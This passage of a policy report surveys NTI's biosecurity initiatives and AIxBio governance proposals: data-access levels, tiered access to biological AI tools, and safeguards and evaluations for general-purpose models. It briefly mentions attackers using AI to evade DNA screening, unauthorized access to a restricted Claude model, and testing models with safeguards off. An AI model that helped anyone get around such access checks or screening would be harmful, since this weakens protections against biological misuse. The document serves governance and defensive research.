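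Many of the same people took part in these events. Andrew Hebbeler, CEPI's director of biosecurity, co-led the planning of NTI's 2021 exercise before he went to work at the White House. Cameron co-wrote the reports on NTI's first two exercises, joined the third as a White House official, advised CEPI on its simulation and returned for NTI's 2025 exercise. CEPI's chair, Jane Halton, went to Munich with Hebbeler in 2024 and took part in NTI's exercise a year later. These ties make it easier for the organizations to cooperate, but they also mean that when two exercises reach similar conclusions, the second adds only a little evidence to the first.

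### A proposal to trace outbreaks of unknown origin

NTI's most ambitious proposal for the United Nations, a Joint Assessment Mechanism, came from its 2020 exercise. In the scenario, scientists trace an engineered flu virus to a state laboratory whose government insists that its work is defensive. Former employees then reveal that the laboratory is a weapons facility and that the virus escaped by accident. The response depended on knowing what had happened, but no international body had the job of finding out. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif et al., 2020), the report on the exercise, proposed the mechanism to do that job.

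Two existing bodies cover parts of the task, but neither is well suited to an outbreak that might be natural, an accident or an attack. The WHO investigates outbreaks, but it is best at handling natural ones and depends on the trust of its member states. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism sends experts to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but only when a state makes the allegation. The UN has used it three times, in Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, always over chemical weapons.

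The fullest account of the plan is NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism*, a white paper that covers events up to late 2023. The WHO would normally investigate first. If the origin remained unclear, the Secretary-General could give the case to the new mechanism, whose small permanent staff would already be monitoring disease reports and public sources such as satellite images and scientific papers. What happened next would depend on the evidence:

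- If the outbreak looked natural, the WHO would take the case back.
- If it looked deliberate, a state could make a formal allegation, and the UN could use its existing weapons mechanism.
- If it looked accidental, the Secretary-General would decide what to do.

NTI wants the mechanism to be able to begin an assessment within 48 hours. But the white paper says getting a team safely into the field would probably take at least several weeks.

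NTI chose the Secretary-General's office because it could call on both the WHO and the UN's weapons investigators. The Secretary-General could also create the mechanism without a General Assembly vote, although the mechanism would still need broad support from governments. If another office handled the politically dangerous cases, the WHO could continue its health work in a country under suspicion. The Security Council is a less promising route because it did not agree to investigate when Russia brought it a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022.

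The WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in 2021 to design a framework for investigating the origins of new pathogens and to apply it to COVID-19. Its June 2025 report on COVID-19 was inconclusive. NTI considers SAGO valuable but argues that it can only advise, because it has no permanent investigative staff. In principle, SAGO would advise the new mechanism on scientific methods, and the mechanism would gather and analyze evidence. The mechanism's staff would include a WHO liaison officer.

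Under the plan, a government that refuses to admit WHO investigators could also refuse a team from the Secretary-General's office. NTI lists how to encourage cooperation as an open question.

An alternative is to strengthen the mechanism the UN already has. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, describe a ten-day field exercise in Berlin in 2022 with 19 experts from 16 countries. They conclude that the existing mechanism is "well placed to investigate suspicious disease outbreaks". They don't discuss NTI's proposal, and all of them had helped to organize or evaluate the exercise. The scenario began with a government that suspected an attack and asked for an investigation, so the exercise didn't test the situation that most concerns NTI, in which no government is willing to make an accusation.

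Others have proposed going further, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He suggested an independent International Biotech Organization that would identify pathogens and give medical advice on the spot. These proposals compete for the same attention and money, but their supporters have rarely attacked one another's ideas.

NTI's mechanism remains a proposal. NTI says it consulted two groups of experts and discussed the idea with diplomats from 16 countries at a lunch hosted by Austria's ambassador to the UN. On its project page, NTI still describes the need for a broad coalition of member states.

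### IBBIS and iGEM

NTI had more success creating an organization that didn't need government approval. It had argued that nobody was working solely to protect modern biotechnology from accidents and misuse. In its report on the 2021 exercise, NTI called for a body that would address risks at every stage of research, from funding to publication. It launched that body, IBBIS, in Munich on February 15, 2024.

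IBBIS is based in Geneva, and NTI found philanthropic donors to cover its first operating costs. Its initial 13 advisers came from 12 countries, including China, India and Pakistan, according to NTI (2024). Some personal ties to NTI remained, as one of the advisers, Angela Kane, was also a senior adviser to NTI and a leading advocate of the Joint Assessment Mechanism.

IBBIS's first tool was the Common Mechanism, DNA synthesis screening software that it offers to DNA providers worldwide. A shared tool lowers the cost of screening, which matters most for small companies, but IBBIS can't force anyone to use it. The software will also need regular improvement, since participants in NTI's 2025 exercise worried that attackers could use AI to evade screening. When IBBIS launched, NTI expected it to expand beyond DNA synthesis within three years, perhaps by helping research funders and publishers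 review risky work.

Piers Millett, the first executive director of IBBIS, came from iGEM, where he had led the safety and security program. That program reviews student teams' projects. Organizers and judges examine each team's materials and planned experiments, and a Safety and Security Committee looks further into any concerns, according to *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*. A commercial partner also screens the projects for hazards.

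In 2016, for example, one team proposed a project on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, the committee spent considerable time with the students, who hadn't expected so much scrutiny. The committee drafted a policy for such projects during that October's competition, consulted leading researchers and published the policy in February 2017, probably much sooner than a regulator would have.

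iGEM's records are also useful for research on how people judge risk. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, researchers asked 49 students and 18 experts to assess the dual-use risks of real past projects and suggest ways to manage them.

NTI has no comparable program for reviewing experiments. It is connected to iGEM through the Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition, NTI's yearly contest for young specialists. NTI's *2024 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition Sponsors* lists iGEM along with groups such as SynBio Africa and the International Federation of Biosafety Associations. The 2022 contest asked how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a subject on which iGEM also co-hosted a workshop.

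### The Bio Funders Compact

Reviewers at iGEM see a project once students have planned it. Funders can act earlier, by refusing to pay for an experiment that seems too dangerous. NTI and CEPI launched the Bio Funders Compact for this purpose in June 2024, at a conference in Sydney. In CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024), signatories make five promises:

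- to review biosafety and biosecurity before funding research
- to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice
- to write a plan for carrying out the pledge
- to put a person or team in charge of the reviews
- to share good practices with other funders

The founding signatories were NTI, CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, then a new philanthropic fund. CEPI has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates and technologies, and seems to be the only large funder of laboratory research among the four. None of the four was a government agency.

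The Compact provides for no outside check. Each signatory writes its own plan and appoints its own reviewers, and there is no stated penalty for breaking the pledge. CEPI has publicly gone furthest in carrying out the pledge. Its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* introduces a policy for the researchers and partners CEPI works with. The policy sets out expectations in nine areas, including risk assessments, sample storage and the protection of sensitive data.

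NTI and CEPI held the first Bio Funders Forum on October 29, 2024, so that funders could compare how they handle these problems. Several attendees weren't founding signatories, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation, Open Philanthropy and PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association. Attending didn't commit them to anything, but according to NTI, they discussed writing DNA synthesis screening into future grant agreements. If large funders did this, companies that sell DNA to researchers would have a commercial reason to screen their orders, even in countries where no law requires it.

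## AI and biology: who guards the data, the tools and the models

DNA synthesis screening happens late, when someone orders the DNA for a dangerous design. AI could help people produce such designs, so NTI | bio and its partners are also looking for earlier safeguards. They are concerned about both biological AI models and general-purpose models. Scientists use biological models, trained on data such as genomes or protein structures, to predict or design biological molecules. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain biology in plain language and increasingly run biological models for a user.

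Safeguards could apply to the training data, the biological models or the general-purpose models. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center have focused on the data, NTI on the biological models (which it usually calls "tools"), and the Frontier Model Forum on the general-purpose models that its member companies build.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's main venue for these questions is the AIxBio Global Forum, which first met in 2024. The forum aims to develop a shared understanding of the risks, spread tools and practices that reduce them, and promote national and international rules. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the forum has more than 25 members and two working groups, one on biological design tools and the other on new developments, risk assessment and evaluations.

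Members who have made their participation public include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Andrew Hebbeler of CEPI, Piers Millett of IBBIS, Sella Nevo of the research organization RAND, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. Others come from India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore. Nobody from Johns Hopkins is on the public list, but the center's director, Tom Inglesby, signed the July 2025 statement from NTI's forum.

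NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns mainly that AI could make it easier for people with little expertise to cause harm and could help experts design pathogens worse than any found in nature. The signatories thought the second danger could become real "within the next few years" without better safeguards. More than 40 people have signed, including Elizabeth Cameron of Brown, Chris Isaac of iGEM and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. They signed as individuals, and the statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular safeguard, which probably made it easier for such a varied group to agree. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced an event in Geneva about the statement, to take place during a meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

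### Restricting the data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The article appeared in *Science* in February, and its twelve authors include Inglesby and Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center. A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describes five Biosecurity Data Levels:

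| Level | New data it covers | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of users' identities |
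| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than natural strains, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance |

Technical security also gets stricter at each level. At Levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a type of secure computer system that several countries already use for medical records. They would run their code on the data there and could take out only results that had passed a check.

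The case for these controls relies partly on models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. Excluding viral proteins from the training of ESM3, a protein model, noticeably lowered its scores on virus-related tests. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tests about human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of the paper's authors found that further training on this kind of data improved Evo 2's predictions. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download the data and add it later.

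This early evidence comes from a few models and mostly concerns prediction. It doesn't show that a model with the missing data could design a working pathogen. The levels also assume that data on how a virus behaves is more useful for harmful purposes than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make predictions from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough that way.

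The proposal covers only new data, which answers the main objection to data controls at NTI's 2025 Munich exercise, that much of the data is already public. Its restricted levels cover only viruses, so data about dangerous bacteria would remain at Level 0. This fits the Center for Health Security's *AIxBio*, which gives top priority to AI that could help start pandemics.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The rules would apply to all scientists, including those in private companies, who escape many current rules because they don't take government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Other countries would need similar rules, since data can easily cross borders.

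According to the *Science* article's abstract, more than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier appeal for data controls in general after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* mistakenly reported that they had endorsed this later framework. Jaime Yassif, the former head of NTI | bio, signed the earlier appeal, as did Inglesby and Pannu.

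### Managing access to the tools

NTI's proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), deals with finished biological models. It is based on the principles that access should depend on how risky the tool is and that security should be balanced against fair access for legitimate users. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders about six existing or planned systems, then consulted a wider group that included Pannu, her Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke, and people from Brown, CEPI, IBBIS and RAND.

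The framework distinguishes between full copies of a model and access through an API, which connects users to a model running on the developer's computers. Someone with a full copy can share it or remove its safeguards. With an API, the developer keeps control and can watch for unusual use, so the checks on users can be one level lighter.

| Risk level | Example | Checks for a full copy | Checks for API use |
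|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether proteins will interact | None | None |
| 2 (low) | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Contact details and affiliation | None |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Also identity, scientific background and a reason for access | Contact details and affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Uses genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory results | Also documents for a specific project | Identity, scientific background and a reason for access |

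At Level 2, a developer could check an institutional email address. At Level 3, it could hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for publications or conference appearances. At Level 4, it could read a grant document or contact a colleague who knows the project. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen, DNA companies often ask for more, including approval from a biosafety officer. NTI's lighter approach makes sense because software doesn't supply the physical material.

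These checks could easily favor scientists at rich, established universities. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria for newer institutions and for the Global South, and one wanted a person, not only software, to judge applications. An API can also widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model.

The framework's weakest part is how a tool gets its level. Ideally, experts on biological weapons would help assess each tool, but many developers can't get that help. They would have to judge their own tools using examples and a list of risk factors, such as whether the model can produce designs unlike anything in nature. NTI plans to work with others on clearer risk levels and to explore building a platform that shows how managed access would work.

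CEPI may provide a practical test sooner with its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform it is developing to help scientists design vaccines and plan trials. In CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Hebbeler calls it "a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers". Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes stricter checks for users who want riskier data or tools. CEPI also plans to use legal agreements with its closest partners and perhaps an AI agent that monitors for misuse.

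Sarah Carter co-wrote both documents, which explains the resemblance to NTI's framework. But unlike NTI, which can only recommend access rules, CEPI can write them into its contracts. CEPI has asked RAND to identify ways people might misuse the platform, and it discussed access with experts at a workshop it held with the WHO's Africa office in Nairobi in March 2026. Technical development has just begun, so nobody yet knows how well the checks will work during an outbreak.

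### Safeguards for general-purpose models

The Frontier Model Forum's members control some of the most widely used general-purpose models. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* describes its goal as a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards, including common ways to decide when a model has become too risky. The workstream consults outside scientists but publishes cautiously, because a report on biological threats could help someone cause harm.

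The Frontier Model Forum also supported the Virology Capabilities Test through the AI Safety Fund. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, designed the test's 322 questions to measure how well models can help with practical problems in virus research. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, SecureBio made the test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The Forum and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio also funded a study in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with AI and others with only the internet. The study addresses a weakness of written tests, which can't show whether a model's answers would help someone at a laboratory bench.

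Sentinel Bio also paid for NTI's framework and is helping CEPI write the rules for CEPI's platform. Sentinel's chief executive, Claire Qureshi, is also a member of NTI's forum. These organizations' support for managed access is therefore less independent than it appears.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classified safeguards for general-purpose models and recommended measures in wider society to complement them. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with other software. The Forum doubted that safeguards inside individual biological tools would be enough once agents use those tools. It suggested combining measures such as access limits, records of what agents do, and human review of high-risk work. It also wants developers to test agents and biological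 tools together, because the combination may be able to do things that neither can do alone.

### One model under all three proposals

Suppose a university group wants to predict how mutations affect the spread of a dangerous human virus, so that vaccine makers can prepare. It plans to train a model on new measurements from its own laboratory.

Under the Johns Hopkins proposal, the group's leader would classify the data before collecting any. The data would probably belong at Level 3 or 4, and an oversight committee would review the classification. The group would then train its model inside a trusted research environment. This could be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

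NTI's framework would probably put the finished model at Level 4. A vaccine researcher elsewhere could use it through an API after proving their identity, showing that they work in science and explaining why they need it. To get a full copy, they would also need to document a specific project and agree not to share the model.

The two proposals conflict slightly over a model's raw weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If developers train a model on high-hazard data inside the secure system, Bloomfield and colleagues would stop them from taking the weights out. NTI would let some Level 4 users have those weights. Carter and Butchello also suggest hosting the weights where users can't download them, which would fit both proposals.

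If the vaccine researcher asked a general-purpose AI agent to run the model, the company behind the agent could follow the Frontier Model Forum's suggestions by asking for extra authorization, recording the agent's actions and having a person review the work. This would help even if the university had checked its users poorly. But the suggestions aren't binding, and a company outside the Forum might do none of this.

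### Disagreements and objections

The three proposals differ most in whom they would bind. Johns Hopkins researchers and their co-authors want legally binding rules written by an independent board. NTI relies on developers and platforms to adopt its framework, though it hopes that funders and governments will later create incentives. The Frontier Model Forum makes suggestions to companies.

They also differ on open release. NTI would let developers publish complete models freely only at Level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good data controls could make it safer to release models openly, because anyone who wanted to add dangerous abilities would lack the data. If they are right, strict controls on a little data could replace looser controls on many tools. But that would work only if governments controlled the right data, and current evidence isn't enough to determine which data that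 is.

NTI supports data controls. In an earlier report, it called for a written framework for managing access to newly generated biological data. Writing for NTI in February 2026, Yassif welcomed the new proposals but left open whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. The *Science* article argues for a narrow range. The question is more unresolved than disputed, and NTI hasn't published an alternative set of data levels.

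The Frontier Model Forum's doubts about individual tools challenge NTI's approach more directly. But the Forum lists data governance and DNA synthesis screening as measures that could help, and NTI also describes managed access as one of several layers of defense. Both organizations would probably agree that imperfect access checks on a tool are better than none.

Checks can fail. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for NTI's forum, describes how Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted cybersecurity partners in April 2026. Reports of unauthorized access appeared within days. A university laboratory with little money for security is unlikely to do better.

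An academic at the University of Virginia raised a different problem in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Universities reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and it took years to persuade promotion committees to value such work. Most committees wouldn't give the same credit for a model with restricted access, and scientists would have to keep paying to host it. The academic admired NTI's framework but doubted that academic laboratories, which build many of the latest models, would adopt its recommendations.

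NTI's framework addresses cost fairly well. Funders could provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and a shared platform could handle the checks. Under the framework, peer review and attempts to reproduce results count as legitimate reasons for access. A platform could also show developers how many people use their tools, and a scientist could cite those figures when applying for promotion. But a promotion committee could ignore them, and NTI doesn't recommend changing promotion rules. Journals are another obstacle, since many require authors to publish their data and tools openly.

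In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same academic asked how such controls would have affected the response in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, before most governments had begun to respond, and vaccine makers were soon using the data. Some of the early studies would probably have fallen under Level 3 or 4. Under the proposal in the *Science* article, expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel might not have met in time or known how serious the outbreak was.

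Lighter controls wouldn't necessarily have caused much delay. GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, already requires users to register and accept its terms. The risk of delay is greater at the upper levels, where scientists would need approval for each use. An exception that began automatically when health authorities reported a new human virus would be safer than one that needed a panel's approval, although it would release some sensitive data that turned out not to be needed.

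### Comparing tests of AI models

All these proposals need some way to tell which AI systems are dangerous. Developers and governments often rely on capability evaluations, which test what a system can do on set tasks. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group to make the results easier to compare. It brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with technical input from SecureBio, whose AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

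The group builds on a taxonomy that the Frontier Model Forum published in December 2024. The taxonomy describes three methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-team exercises, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behavior; and controlled studies, which compare people who use AI with people who don't. It also sorts tests by subject, from general scientific knowledge to a model's ability to carry out biological work on its own.

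NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes what evaluators test from what they can conclude from the result. One laboratory might test a model with its safeguards on and find that it refuses to answer, while another tests it with the safeguards off and finds that it answers well. These results don't contradict each other, because the first is about the safeguards and the second is about the model's underlying ability. Neither result measures biological risk, which also depends on who might use the model and whether they could get materials and do the laboratory work.

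A model may score differently if evaluators set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and they don't always report which setting they used. The group also plans to cover biological AI models and how general-purpose models use them, while the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy covered tests of language models.

The group expects to produce four things at first:

- a shared research agenda
- a taxonomy of evaluations that explains when results are comparable
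- a template for reporting results
- an exercise in which participants use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards and release

Teran reports that several experts want governments and companies to decide, before producing more test results, how much risk they will accept, so the exercise could be especially useful. If participants read a result the same way but make different decisions, the exercise would show that they disagree about acceptable risk, not the evidence. The group can't settle that disagreement because it won't make release decisions for anyone. It also won't run or certify tests of individual models, or audit or endorse companies' safety policies.

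Participants may discuss only lawfully public information, and only in general terms. They may not share details that could help someone misuse biology or get around a model's safeguards. NTI doesn't publish the membership list. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they prevent the group from examining unpublished tests, which may include the most worrying results.

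NTI and the Frontier Model Forum appear to have no formal agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, doesn't list one. Their documented links are shared participants and citations. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and a Google DeepMind staff member sits on NTI's forum. SecureBio has worked with both organizations. NTI's working group cites the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents cites the *Science* article on data and several RAND studies, but nothing by NTI.
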